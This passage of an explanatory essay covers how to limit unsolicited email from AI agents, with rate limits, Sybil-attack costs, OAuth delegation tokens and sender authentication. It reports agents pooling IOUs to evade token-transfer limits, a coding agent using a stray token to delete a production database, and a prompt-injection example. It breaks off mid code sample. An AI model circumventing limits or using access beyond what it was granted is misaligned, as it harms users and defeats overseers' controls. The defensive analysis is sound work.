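The company also has reasons to like cold emails. In October, iLands' front page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, celebrated an agent whose "one careful email" to the philosopher Henry Shevlin led to a paid commission. It also featured another agent that had emailed the philosopher Toby Ord and became the first on record to earn real dollars. A ban on writing to strangers would have prevented both emails.

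### Forty emails from agents that obey the limit

Suppose that iLands had allowed each agent only one email a day, far below any of the published limits in the previous section. The number reaching one particular person would be

emails a day = N × m × p

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of emails each may send and p is the share of those emails that go to this person. On 25 September, iLands displayed more than 81,000 active agents. If each sends its one email and one agent in 2,000 picks the same professor, the professor receives 81,000 × 1 × 1/2,000 = 40.5 emails a day, although every agent has obeyed the limit.

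That is nearly six times the seven emails a day that Sebo reported. Only about one agent in 11,000 had to email him each day to produce those seven. A limit of one email per agent per day would not have reduced the number he received, unless some agents were emailing him more than once a day.

PawLogic could lower the limit further, but to get the professor down to one email a day, it would have to restrict each agent to one email about every 40 days, which is longer than the 11 days it took Lelo to run out of tokens. The interval would also need constant adjustment, because it has to double whenever the number of agents doubles. That number is uncertain. Lider wrote in mid-October of more than 90,000 active agents, but the company's page showed 77,508 on 23 October, counting those in normal or low-power mode.

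A limit that counts by recipient avoids all this. If PawLogic lets each outside address receive one first message a day from all its agents together, the professor gets at most one a day, whether there are 81,000 agents or a million. Every sender adds to the same count for each recipient, whereas Google's limit on the number of recipients restricts how many people one sender can reach.

Cross-agent deduplication can work the same way. Before an agent's email goes out, the service looks up the recipient's address in a shared table of everyone its agents have contacted. If another agent wrote to that address within, say, the last 90 days, the service refuses the email. Otherwise it records the address and sends the email. The service has to check and record the address in one indivisible step, or two agents writing in the same second could both find no record and email the same person. It should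 also recognise different forms of the same address, since Gmail delivers mail for "j.smith" and "jsmith" to the same inbox.

Deduplication by text would be much weaker, because the two emails to DB Pro's founder offered different services and an agent can easily reword a pitch. Tang did not say which kind of deduplication the company was considering.

Under either a daily limit or a 90-day rule, the service has to choose which agent gets to write. First come, first served is the easiest method, but a request for money may then block a later email correcting a published paper. It also allows abuse, because someone could have an agent write to a journalist just after midnight every day to block all the others. A service can reduce the damage by counting only first messages and letting replies through. It could also collect the surplus in a daily digest, so that a professor gets one email listing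 40 offers and can read whichever look worthwhile.

### Limits in layers

Counting only by recipient also leaves a gap, because a rule of one first message per person still allows a single agent to write to a million different people. A service therefore needs several limit keys at once.

| Limit key | Who can count by it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The operator, or the company hosting the agent | Many agents that each send a little |
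| Account | The platform | One agent or operator with several accounts |
| Operator | The hosting company, or a platform that knows which accounts belong together | Many unrelated operators |
| Hosting company | The company itself, or a mail provider that recognises its domain | Mail from all its agents to one person |
| Recipient | The hosting company for its own agents, and the recipient's mail provider for everything that arrives | One message each to a million people |

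A hosting company such as PawLogic runs agents for many users. The user who creates an iLands agent is the closest thing to its operator, but PawLogic runs the software, and the user may not know whom the agent is writing to.

The layers work together only if a message has to pass all of them. With token buckets, for example, the service keeps a separate bucket for each agent, account, operator, recipient and so on, and a message needs a token from every bucket that applies to it. The service should check all of these buckets before removing any tokens. If it took the agent's token first and then found the recipient's bucket empty, the agent would lose part of its allowance on a message that was never sent.

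Suppose a service allows 20 emails a day per agent, 100 per operator and 50,000 for the whole company, and each recipient can get at most two first messages a day. Each agent has one account, and every email goes to a different person except in the fourth row.

| What the agents try in one day | Emails tried | Limit reached | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, stuck in a loop, writes to 500 strangers | 500 | Agent | 20 |
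| One operator's 50 agents write to 20 strangers each | 1,000 | Operator | 100 |
| 80,000 operators' agents write to one stranger each | 80,000 | Hosting company | 50,000 |
| 40 operators' agents each write to the same professor | 40 | Recipient | 2 |
| One agent answers 15 customers | 15 | None | 15 |

The cases in the first four rows each need a different limit. The limits per agent and per operator also stop a few agents stuck in loops from using up the company-wide limit of 50,000 emails, which would leave the agent in the last row unable to answer its customers. The company can still reach that limit on a busy day, as in the third row, so the service might exempt replies from it.

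PawLogic is in an unusually good position to enforce such a system for email. Every message that Smith received came from the domain iLands.app, so the company could count them all before they left. A recipient's mail provider could also count messages from that domain. But iLands agents also act on other platforms. According to the company's front page, 5,210 of them had acted on X by 23 October. Another agent, favour_ilands, posts on DEV, a site for programmers, and says there that it runs on iLands. Its 12 October post, *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), examined Smith's article and then invited readers to send in claims for checking. The invitation is much less intrusive than a cold email, since people have to come to the page to see it, but a limit on iLands email wouldn't cover it.

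Different companies see different parts of an agent's activity. If an operator splits its agents' traffic evenly across three mail providers, each provider sees only a third of it. The recipient's provider sees everything that arrives in the recipient's inbox, whoever sent it, but usually can't tell which agents share an operator.

Commercial tools tend to count by account. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, shows developers how to set a limit of 200 emails a day for a group of accounts. The limit applies to each account separately, so ten accounts can send 2,000 emails a day. Nylas also recommends a tighter hourly limit.

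Nylas' *Restrict AI agent email recipients* describes a stricter method, an *allowlist* of people or domains the agent may write to. This works well for an agent that deals only with colleagues or known customers, but it would stop a sales agent from contacting new customers. For such agents, Nylas recommends omitting the allowlist and relying more on volume limits, human approval and checks for unusual activity towards any one recipient.

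Some hosts advertise the absence of limits. AgentMail, which provides inboxes for agents, promises "no restrictive rate/sending limits" in an undated company profile, along with inboxes that a program can create by itself. It does offer permissions and other safeguards, but its prices rise with the amount of mail, so a strict limit would reduce its revenue. The people who receive the mail pay it nothing. A recipient's mail provider has better reasons to impose a limit, because the complaints would come from its own customers.

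### What another account costs

Limits on agents, accounts and operators all assume that the platform can tell when two of them are the same. In a *Sybil attack*, someone escapes a limit or gains influence by controlling many accounts that appear to be separate. John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the attack in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He wrote about networks in which computers store copies of each other's files. The copies are meant to be on independent machines, but one machine posing as ten may end up holding all of them.

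Douceur considered whether the computers could detect this by testing each other. They might give every supposed participant a hard puzzle and require an answer within a few seconds. A machine posing as ten participants would then have to solve ten puzzles at once. This limits the attack without preventing it, because an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten. And if the tests aren't simultaneous, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number. He concluded that the attack is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

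A mail provider or social network can act as the central authority, but this only helps if it checks something that is hard to duplicate. Suppose that a new account costs c, in money or effort, and can send k messages before the platform blocks it. Someone who keeps opening new accounts then pays

price per message = c/k

and can send as many messages as they can afford. If an account costs $1 and can send 100 messages, each message costs one cent. By the earlier rough estimate, an unwanted email costs its recipient 50 cents. To charge the sender that much, the platform would have to raise the price of the account to $50 or block it after two messages. A daily limit makes k look smaller than it is, because an account that sends 100 messages a day and survives for ten days has sent 1,000.

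Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had a c close to zero. The security company Wiz reported in February that only about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents, about 88 each, and that nothing limited how fast a simple script could register more. If Moltbook had allowed each agent one post a day, the average owner could still have posted 88 times a day, and an owner with a script could have kept registering agents to post more. The number of registered agents also didn't indicate how many people were taking part.

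On iLands, the cost of a new agent may even be negative. Lider reports that each one starts with 3,000 to 10,000 free tokens, worth roughly $3 to $10, while waking a dormant agent takes at least 3,000. If the app lets the same person register again, replacing an exhausted agent is cheaper than reviving it, and the replacement comes with a fresh sending allowance. Users also share codes that help keep their own agents active when an acquaintance signs up, which is another reason to create accounts.

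An agent may be able to get around its limit without a new account. According to PawLogic, a group of agents called Sanctuary pooled tokens during the iLands beta test to rescue others that were about to go dormant. When the company restricted how many tokens agents could transfer in a day, Sanctuary started recording IOUs and settling them later, which let it extend credit that the restriction did not count. Email limits could have a similar weakness. Agents can hire each other, so one that had used up its daily email could pay another to send the next message. There is no evidence that any did this. A limit per recipient would count both agents' emails.

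A limit per recipient also works better against the Sybil attack than the others do. A sender who opens a thousand new accounts still can't send any more messages to the same inbox. The new accounts do let the sender reach more inboxes, so a high c/k is still useful against a flood of single emails to very many people.

### Charging the newcomer

Platforms can raise c by making accounts harder to open, but this also burdens honest newcomers. The burden per account is greater for them, because an established spammer can automate the process and spread the effort over many accounts.

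If a platform requires a phone number for each account, the attacker has to obtain numbers, and c becomes the price of one. The requirement excludes people who have no phone of their own and deters those with good reasons not to link the account to one, such as a source writing to a journalist. Accepting one number for several accounts helps families who share a phone, but it divides the attacker's cost per account by the number of accounts allowed.

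Waiting periods do little to slow an attacker who plans ahead. Suppose that an account must be 30 days old before it can write to strangers. An attacker who registers 100 accounts every day waits 30 days for the first batch, and then has 100 newly eligible accounts every day. Each honest newcomer also has to wait 30 days, which may be too long for someone applying for a job. A waiting period does help against unplanned attacks, and it gives the platform time to notice that the accounts are related.

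A platform can use deposits to treat the two groups differently, because it can return the money to senders who behave well. Suppose a first message to a stranger requires a deposit of 50 cents, which the sender loses if the recipient reports the message as spam. If recipients report 2 per cent of a sender's messages, the sender loses an average of one cent per message. If they report 60 per cent, the average is 30 cents. But most people delete unwanted mail without reporting it. If they report only 5 per cent of it, the spammer loses 2.5 cents per message, and the difference between the two senders is small. A newcomer also needs to have the money for the deposit, and can lose it if a recipient reports an honest message out of spite.

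BaseMail, a project from a programming competition, is a small working example. Senders put up tokens to write, and both sides receive a bonus when the recipient replies. Its description lists 49 AI agents and just over 400 "email events", too few to show how the scheme would handle determined abuse. The bonus is an obvious target, since a person with two accounts could collect it by having them reply to each other.

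A milder approach is to give new accounts a small allowance for writing to strangers and increase it as recipients reply. Google similarly sets a lower daily limit for trial Workspace accounts, although the increase doesn't depend on replies. If the allowance is five messages in the first month, even a $1 account costs an attacker 20 cents per message, while ordinary users might never notice the limit because most newcomers need to write to only a few strangers. It would still hurt a new business that has to find its first customers by email, and an attacker could again raise the allowance by having accounts reply to each other.

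### A thousand legitimate emails in one inbox

In November 2026, the security company Fortra described an attack that gets past every limit on senders because the emails come from innocent websites. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers, who didn't need access to the victim's mailbox, entered the victim's email address into newsletter and registration forms on many unrelated websites. Each website then sent its usual subscription email. At their peak, the campaigns delivered about 1,000 emails a day to a victim and 10,000 in total.

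Fortra saw some signs that the attackers had used an AI agent told to search web pages for subscription boxes, but this is only a suspicion, and an ordinary script can fill in forms too. If they did use an agent, it sent none of the emails itself, so a limit on its outgoing mail would have had nothing to count. Each website sent the victim very little, and most of the site's other mail presumably went to people who had asked for it.

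The flood of permitted emails also helped the attackers attempt an intrusion. Some of the emails were phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other information, and the volume could hide real security alerts and payment notices. The attackers then called victims through Microsoft Teams, posing as the company's own technical support, and offered instructions that would supposedly stop the emails. Following these instructions could give the attackers access to the victim's account or computer.

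Because the individual emails could look normal and contain no harmful links, Fortra advised security teams to compare the number of emails each person receives with that person's usual number, and to investigate any sudden rise that involves many unrelated senders and the typical wording of subscription emails. Many of the emails came through well-known delivery services, mainly Mailchimp and its sister service Mandrill. If a company's spam filter makes exceptions for such services, it will let those emails through, which can make the attack harder to contain.

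Detecting the flood is easier than limiting it. If the victim's mail provider accepted only 100 emails a day for each inbox, the subscription emails would use up the allowance early in the day and the provider would refuse the bank's warning about a suspicious payment, making the attack more effective. It would be safer for the provider to deliver mail from senders the victim already knows and hold subscription emails from new ones in a separate folder. Someone would still have to check that folder, because a first warning from an unfamiliar sender could get lost there.

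Delivery services can intervene earlier because they see sign-ups for many websites at once. When an address rapidly joins one mailing list after another, Mailchimp automatically blocks it from joining more for 24 hours. Its customers can also ask it to temporarily block subscriptions for a particular address. Mailchimp counts sign-ups by recipient across unrelated websites, but only for the lists it hosts. Fortra also found emails from Amazon SES and SendGrid. Unless the delivery services share their counts, an address that Mailchimp has blocked can still be signed up for lists through the others.

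## Giving each agent a credential of its own

A platform can enforce a limit per agent only if it can tell which agent is acting. Often it can't, because the agent logs in as the person it works for. A *credential* is data that proves to a service who is acting or what they may do, such as a password or an API key. If Alice gives an agent her mail password and it sends 200 emails overnight, the mail service records them as hers, and nothing in the record distinguishes them from emails she typed herself.

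Giving personal and company logins to agents has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, explains that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they log the user's own. When they do, the platform can't slow the agent down without slowing the user down too.

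### Four ways to let an agent in

Alice has three alternatives to sharing her password. Her company can run all its agents through one *service account*, which belongs to software instead of a person. The company can instead open a separate account for each agent. Or Alice can keep her own account and give each agent a *delegated token*, which grants temporary access to part of it.

| Arrangement | What the service sees | What it can limit | What revoking it does |
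|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own login | Alice | Alice and her agents together | A new password locks out every agent that used the old one |
| Shared service account | The company's software | All the agents together | Every agent stops |
| Separate account per agent | The agent, but not always whom it works for | Each agent | One agent stops |
| Delegated token with both names | Alice and the agent | Alice, the agent or both | One agent stops |

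A shared service account keeps the agents' actions apart from Alice's. But Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), a post from a company that sells identity software, points out that the log shows only that the service account acted. Stopping one misbehaving agent also means closing the account for all of them.

The AI Village gives each agent its own account, so Sage could have closed Claude Opus's mailbox and left the other agents' open. But each account comes with its own sending allowance, whereas ten agents using delegated tokens to send through Alice's one Workspace account would share her 2,000 messages a day if the platform counts by account.

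### What Alice agrees to

Delegated tokens usually come from OAuth, the standard behind many of the buttons that connect one online service to another. Suppose Alice runs a bookshop and wants an agent to answer customers' emails. The agent's software sends her to a page run by her mail provider, which lists the permissions the software is requesting, such as reading and sending mail. Alice logs in there, so the agent never receives her password, and she approves or refuses the request.

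If she agrees, the provider's *authorization server*, the system that issues tokens, sends the software a one-time code. The software exchanges the code for an *access token* and attaches it to every request the agent makes. (Access tokens have nothing to do with the tokens in a token bucket or the ones that iLands agents spend.)

Three entries limit what the token can do. The *scope* lists the permitted kinds of action, the *audience* is the service that should accept the token, and the *expiry* is when it stops working. An agent can't use a token with a scope for reading mail to send mail, or use a token meant for the mail service at Alice's bank.

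A credential's scope can be only as precise as the service allows. Auth0 contrasts a general permission to change billing data with a permission to issue refunds under $50. A mail provider could similarly offer a reply-only scope, which would let Alice's agent answer customers but not write to strangers. The credential would then partly enforce the recipient's permission.

Many access tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. The API keys that OpenAI's agents apparently found on the open web had the same weakness. NIST points to a remedy called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), in which the software has to sign each request with a private key that it never sends. A thief who copies only the token can't use it.

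An ordinary OAuth token may also identify the program that requested it. But thousands of people can run the same program, and South calls this kind of identifier uninformative. The token needs another entry to identify Alice's particular agent.

### Naming Alice and her agent in one token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued the document in January 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent's software sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents Alice, and an *actor token*, which represents the agent. The server checks both and, if its policy allows, returns a token like this:

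```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "mail.example",
  "exp": 1793614500,
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent"
  }
}
```

"iss" identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" is the audience. The expiry, "exp", is in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:15 UTC on 2 November 2026. The subject, "sub", is Alice, whose authority the agent is using. "act" identifies the agent as the *actor*, the party making the request. The server normally signs the token, so the agent can't add a permission or remove its own name without invalidating the signature.

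If the software sends only the subject token, the new token can identify only Alice. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, because the agent gets some of Alice's rights and the mail service can't distinguish it from her. With *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as her representative. The standard allows both, so a provider may support token exchange and still record everything under Alice's name. Alice's token can also carry a "may_act" entry identifying who may act for her, which the server can check before issuing the new token.

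With both names in the token, the mail service can apply layered limits like those described earlier, such as 20 emails a day for the mail agent and 100 for all of Alice's agents together.

### Bringing in a second agent

Suppose that the mail agent asks a sorting agent to find all the complaints about late orders. The mail agent requests another exchange, with its own token as the subject token and the sorting agent's as the actor token. The server returns:

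```
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "mail.example",
  "exp": 1793613900,
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sorting-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "mail-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

Alice is still the subject. The outer "act" entry identifies the sorting agent, which is now making the requests, and the inner one identifies the mail agent, which gave it the job. If the sorting agent brought in a third agent, that agent's entry would be outermost and the other two would each move one level inward.

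When the mail service decides whether to allow a request, the standard says it must consider only the token's top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the service has blocked the mail agent after complaints, it may not reject the sorting agent's token just because the mail agent is listed in it as an earlier actor. For the block to apply here, the authorization server would have had to refuse the token exchange.

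If the service applies rate limits only by current actor, an agent that has used up its allowance can continue through a new helper, as iLands agents might by hiring one another. Counting by subject prevents this, because Alice is still the subject of every token in the chain.

### Less authority at each step

Each hand-over should pass on only what the next agent needs. In the example, the authority shrinks as follows:

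| Who holds it | Permitted actions | Ends | Emails it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Everything her account allows | When she closes the account | 2,000 a day |
| Mail agent | Reading and sending | 10:15 | 20 |
| Sorting agent | Reading | 10:05 | 0 |

For scope and expiry the rule is simple:

new scope ⊆ old scope

new expiry ≤ old expiry

The symbol ⊆ means that every permission in the new token was already in the old one. Token exchange does not guarantee this because the standard leaves such policies to each deployment. The authorization server therefore has to refuse any request for permissions that the old token lacks.

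South compares this central method with tokens that agents can narrow by themselves. Asking the server each time keeps policy in one place and makes revocation easier, but it adds a delay. With a *macaroon*, a token format designed for this purpose, the holder adds a restriction such as "read only" and replaces the signature:

new signature = H(old signature, restriction)

The function H is practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on only the new signature, so the next agent can add restrictions but can't recover the old signature to remove existing ones. The service knows the secret behind the first signature and can recompute the whole series to check it. Agents can pass on a token without contacting the service, but the service may then not know which agents hold one.

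Numerical allowances need more care than permissions, because copying them increases the total. If the mail agent may send 20 emails and gives three helpers an allowance of 20 each, the four agents can send 80, although no helper has more than the mail agent had. Either the mail agent has to split its 20 with the helpers, or the service has to count all four agents' emails against a single limit of 20. Only counting by the service is dependable with macaroons, because a holder can make any number of copies without the issuer finding out.

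### Revoking one agent

To stop the mail agent, Alice opens her account settings and withdraws its grant. The authorization server then stops issuing tokens for that agent. Her password still works, and so does the agent that manages her calendar, because the server keeps a separate grant for each agent.

An access token that the mail agent already holds may keep working until it expires, unless the mail service asks the server about every request. The possible damage is easy to estimate:

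emails after revocation ≤ sending rate × time until expiry

At six emails a minute, an agent with 15 minutes left can send another 90. With 24 hours left, it could send 8,640, but the account's daily limit would stop it at 2,000. South suggests also limiting how many times a credential can be used. If the token is good for only 20 emails, the agent can't send more than 20, however slowly the revocation spreads.

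OAuth has *refresh tokens*, which let software obtain new access tokens without asking Alice to approve each one, so access tokens can expire quickly without inconveniencing her. A stolen refresh token is more dangerous than a stolen access token because the thief can use it to obtain new access tokens too. Auth0 keeps the refresh token in a vault that the agent can't open and, for each operation, gives the agent an access token that lasts minutes. Auth0 sells this vault, but the reasoning applies to any system that keeps refresh tokens away from the agent.

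Revocation is harder once the mail agent has passed on authority. Token exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so the sorting agent's token may remain valid after the mail agent's grant is withdrawn. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to pass revocations down the chain. South considers the problem largely unsolved, especially for tokens whose scope agents narrow offline. The Shared Signals Framework, a protocol that lets services notify each other of revocations in near real time, is a partial remedy.

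Revoking an agent's access is harder still when it shares a helper with another agent. Suppose Alice's mail agent and calendar agent both use the same agent to look up addresses, and she revokes the mail agent's access. Stopping the lookup agent would break the calendar, but leaving it alone would let it keep the authority it got from the mail agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, a system that treats delegations as links in a network. VERA cuts the link from the mail agent and lets the lookup agent keep working as long as another valid path connects it to Alice.

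### How an agent proves which agent it is

A token exchange needs an actor token, so the agent must first prove its own identity. It could use a password stored in a configuration file, but anyone who reads the file could pose as the agent. *Workload identity* avoids stored passwords by having the computing system confirm the identity of the programs it runs.

The best-known framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). Software called SPIRE checks where and how a program is running, gives it a short-lived identity document, and replaces that document automatically. If Alice's company runs the mail agent on its own servers, SPIRE can recognise the agent and issue it a document that other company services can verify. The agent can then use this document to obtain delegated tokens.

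SPIFFE depends on control of the servers. An outside company can't see Alice's machines and, as South notes, may not trust them. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, add that SPIFFE verifies which program or machine is running, but not which model is running or how the model behaves. The mail agent could keep the same identity even if someone replaced its model.

*Decentralised identifiers*, or DIDs, are meant to work between organisations that share no system. The agent's operator generates a pair of cryptographic keys and derives the identifier from the public key. Anyone can look up a document that contains the public key, and the agent proves the identifier is its own by signing with the private key. An issuer, such as Alice's company, can then certify that the agent works for her by signing a separate *verifiable credential*.

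A DID by itself does nothing against a Sybil attack. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid ones at negligible cost, which makes c, the price of a new account in the earlier formula, almost zero. Verifiable credentials can make identities scarce only if the issuer limits how many it signs. Copying is another problem, because anyone who copies an agent together with its private key has two agents with the same identity. Ramil and colleagues propose adding fingerprints of the agent's model and behaviour, so that a service could notice when someone swaps the model. Their design is a proposal, and it does not rely on special hardware to protect the running program.

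### Standards still in draft

Token exchange is an established standard, but most of the additions that agents need are still drafts. McGuinness (2026) found no consistent way to represent an agent and its principal across different kinds of OAuth token. His draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one and would also let systems classify actors by type, so a service could recognise an AI agent without guessing from its name.

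Other drafts concern the chain of earlier agents. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving or checking a delegation path. They propose six formats that reveal different amounts of that path. A related draft, *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), specifies when a service could treat the nested "act" entries as authoritative. *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) would attach a signed receipt for each hand-over, which would give the mail service evidence that the mail agent had taken part.

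The IETF has not approved any of these as standards, and Internet-Drafts expire unless someone renews them. McGuinness's April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026. South mentions products from Microsoft and Okta that already manage identities for agents, but warns that separate proprietary systems could leave an agent needing a different identity for each.

NIST started asking for advice on agent identity and authorization in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list OAuth and SPIFFE among six candidate standards for a demonstration project. They ask how an agent should prove its authority for a particular action, and how to give it the minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference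 listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's four authors.

NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still lists the status of its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* as "Soliciting Comments". (The site now writes "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the responses and aims to produce a practical guide with worked examples. The guide may do little for people like Jeff Sebo, who received dozens of emails from iLands agents, because Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents within companies and exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

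An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced broader guidance, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for managing agents is *traceable identity*, under which each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time. An agent can still delegate work to a helper if the helper gets a narrower token of its own instead of a copy. The identity should let others check whom they are dealing with, trace actions to an agent and intervene when it malfunctions.

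Under the Singapore guidance, the agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, the organisation using the agent decides what each one permits, and the cloud provider ties them to the machines where the agent runs. Organisations still have to decide what happens to an agent that is still running after the user who authorised it logs out. The principle is not a legal requirement.

### An identified agent can still do harm

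A perfect credential would not have made the Village's thank-you emails welcome. Zhou and Zhang distinguish identifying who is acting from deciding what they may do, but neither step determines whether the recipient wants the message.

A misled agent also presents a valid credential. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden instructions for the mail agent to forward a message to everyone in Alice's address book. This is *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. If the agent obeys, the mail service has no reason to refuse, because the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for sending mail. A scope that allowed only replies would have blocked most of the messages. Even under the broader scope, the allowance of 20 emails would have limited the damage.

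Agents can also pick up credentials that nobody meant them to use. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Auth0, which uses the case to promote its products. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when its credential didn't match. It found another token with enough permissions and sent a single command that deleted the database and backups in nine seconds. Even a carefully limited credential for the agent would not have helped while it could still get a more powerful one. Binding the more powerful token to a private key might have helped, provided that the agent couldn't also get the key.

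Tokens also help only when agents use them. An agent that controls Alice's browser can send mail through the session she has already opened, and South considers the agent's actions nearly impossible to tell from hers. Some agents can now sign their web requests so that outside sites recognise them, but the signature doesn't limit the agent's authority over Alice's account.

All this is hard to administer when a company runs large numbers of short-lived agents. Suppose each of a company's 500 employees starts 20 agents a day, each for a single task. The company then has to create and retire 10,000 identities a day, or 2.5 million in a year of 250 working days. If it forgets to retire one in a thousand, it accumulates 2,500 unused identities a year. South warns that an agent whose credentials have been revoked may still have registrations and trust relationships that an attacker could exploit,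 so the company has to delete the identity itself in every connected system.

Automatic registration makes it easier to give each agent a credential, but the credential may not show who is responsible for the agent. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has relied on a method that lets any program register itself and receive credentials. According to South, this leads to many anonymous programs with no link to a developer or organisation that could answer for them. Each program has its own identifier, but a sender who reaches a limit can register again and get a new one.

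Auth0 suggests separating an agent's lasting identity from the temporary credential for each task. Alice's company could register the mail agent once and give every run a short-lived token under that registration. The service should then count emails against the registered agent and against Alice, rather than against each run. Otherwise an agent could get a new allowance of 20 emails by restarting.

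## What an outside recipient can check about the sender

Alice's mail provider can read the token that identifies her and her agent, but the people the agent emails never see it. Suppose the agent writes to Bob, a book collector who has never heard of her shop, to offer him a first edition. Alice knows that an agent wrote the message and what she told it to do, but Bob gets only the text, a sender's address and some technical data that mail servers add. His mail provider can check part of that data.

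### Three checks on one email

Every email carries two sender addresses. Bob sees the one in the From line, alice@bookshop.example. The other is the *envelope sender*, where servers return undeliverable mail, and most mail programs hide it. A sender can write anything in either, so mail providers use three checks to catch forgeries.

*Sender Policy Framework*, or SPF, checks the server. Alice's shop publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list is in the DNS, the public directory that translates domain names into IP addresses:

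```
bookshop.example   "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all"
```

This list permits one IP address, and "-all" excludes all others. When a server connects to deliver the email, Bob's provider looks up the list for the domain in the envelope sender and checks whether the server's IP address is on it. SPF often fails for forwarded mail. If Bob's old address forwards Alice's message to his new one, the message arrives from a server that Alice never listed.

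*DomainKeys Identified Mail*, or DKIM, checks a signature. The shop's mail server holds a private key, and the shop publishes the matching public key in the DNS. Before sending the email, the server signs a fingerprint of the text together with headers such as the From line, then adds the signature and a domain name to the email. Bob's provider fetches the public key for that domain and verifies the signature. The check still works after forwarding, as long as no server along the way has changed the signed parts.

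Neither check has to involve the domain that Bob sees. A fraudster could register cheap.example, pass SPF and DKIM for that domain, and still put Alice's address in the From line. *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance*, or DMARC, closes this gap. An email passes if

(SPF passes and its domain matches the From line) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From line)

The shop can also publish a policy asking other providers to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails.

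| Who sends the email | Domain in the From line | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, typing it herself | bookshop.example | Pass |
| Alice's agent, using her account | bookshop.example | Pass |
| A thief with Alice's password | bookshop.example | Pass |
| A fraudster with his own server | bookshop.example | Fail |
| The same fraudster, using a domain he registered | rare-books.example | Pass |

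The checks authenticate a domain and its servers, so they can't distinguish the first three rows. They reveal even less about an ordinary Gmail account, because all personal users share the domain gmail.com. An email that an agent sends from such an account passes every check, and Bob's provider learns only that it came through Google. Bob has to trust Google for the name before the @ sign, and he can't find out whether a person or an agent sent the email.

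### A letter from an agent's own mail server

An agent doesn't necessarily need a mail provider. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published two letters from senders that described themselves as AI agents. The first sender, which signed as "Tenner", claimed to be a copy of Anthropic's Claude with a rented server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. It said its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity.

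Tenner claimed to have set up its own mail server without a domain, a payment card or a phone number. It used sslip.io, a service that provides a hostname for any IP address, and mail standards allow a server to receive mail under such a name. By its own count, other servers accepted six of its seven messages. One server refused the seventh because it found no *reverse DNS* record, which translates an IP address back into a name. Whoever owns the block of IP addresses controls that record, so an agent with full control of a rented server still can't create it.

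Schneier doesn't confirm any of this, and a person could have written the letter. Accepted messages may also have gone straight to a spam folder. Tenner didn't mention SPF, DKIM or DMARC, so it is unclear whether the six messages passed those checks. If the story is true, large providers such as Google accepted mail from a sender that had proved almost nothing about itself, and a smaller, stricter provider refused it for a reason unrelated to AI.

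The second sender, agentatwork.xyz, reported that it had relayed the letter through a provider at moltpass.club because most mail providers wouldn't accept mail from its own server. Domain checks could at best have confirmed that the letter came through the relay. The sender invited Schneier to verify it at its own website. If that site acknowledged the letter, he would know that whoever controls the site had sent it, but not whether the sender was an AI.

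### Signing a web request

Websites also have trouble identifying the agents that visit them. Each visitor's software names itself in a line of text called a *user agent string*, but any program can copy another's. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that IP addresses aren't much more reliable, because cloud companies share them among customers and reassign them.

In February 2024 the IETF published *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), a general method for signing parts of a web request. In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed *Web Bot Auth*, a set of rules for using these signatures to identify bots and agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

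Suppose that Alice also uses a book-buying agent, which runs on a service at agent.example and visits a wholesaler's website. The service generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a *key directory*, a file at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent then signs each request and adds three fields:

```
GET /first-editions HTTP/1.1
Host: wholesaler.example
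Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1793613600;expires=1793613660;
                 keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
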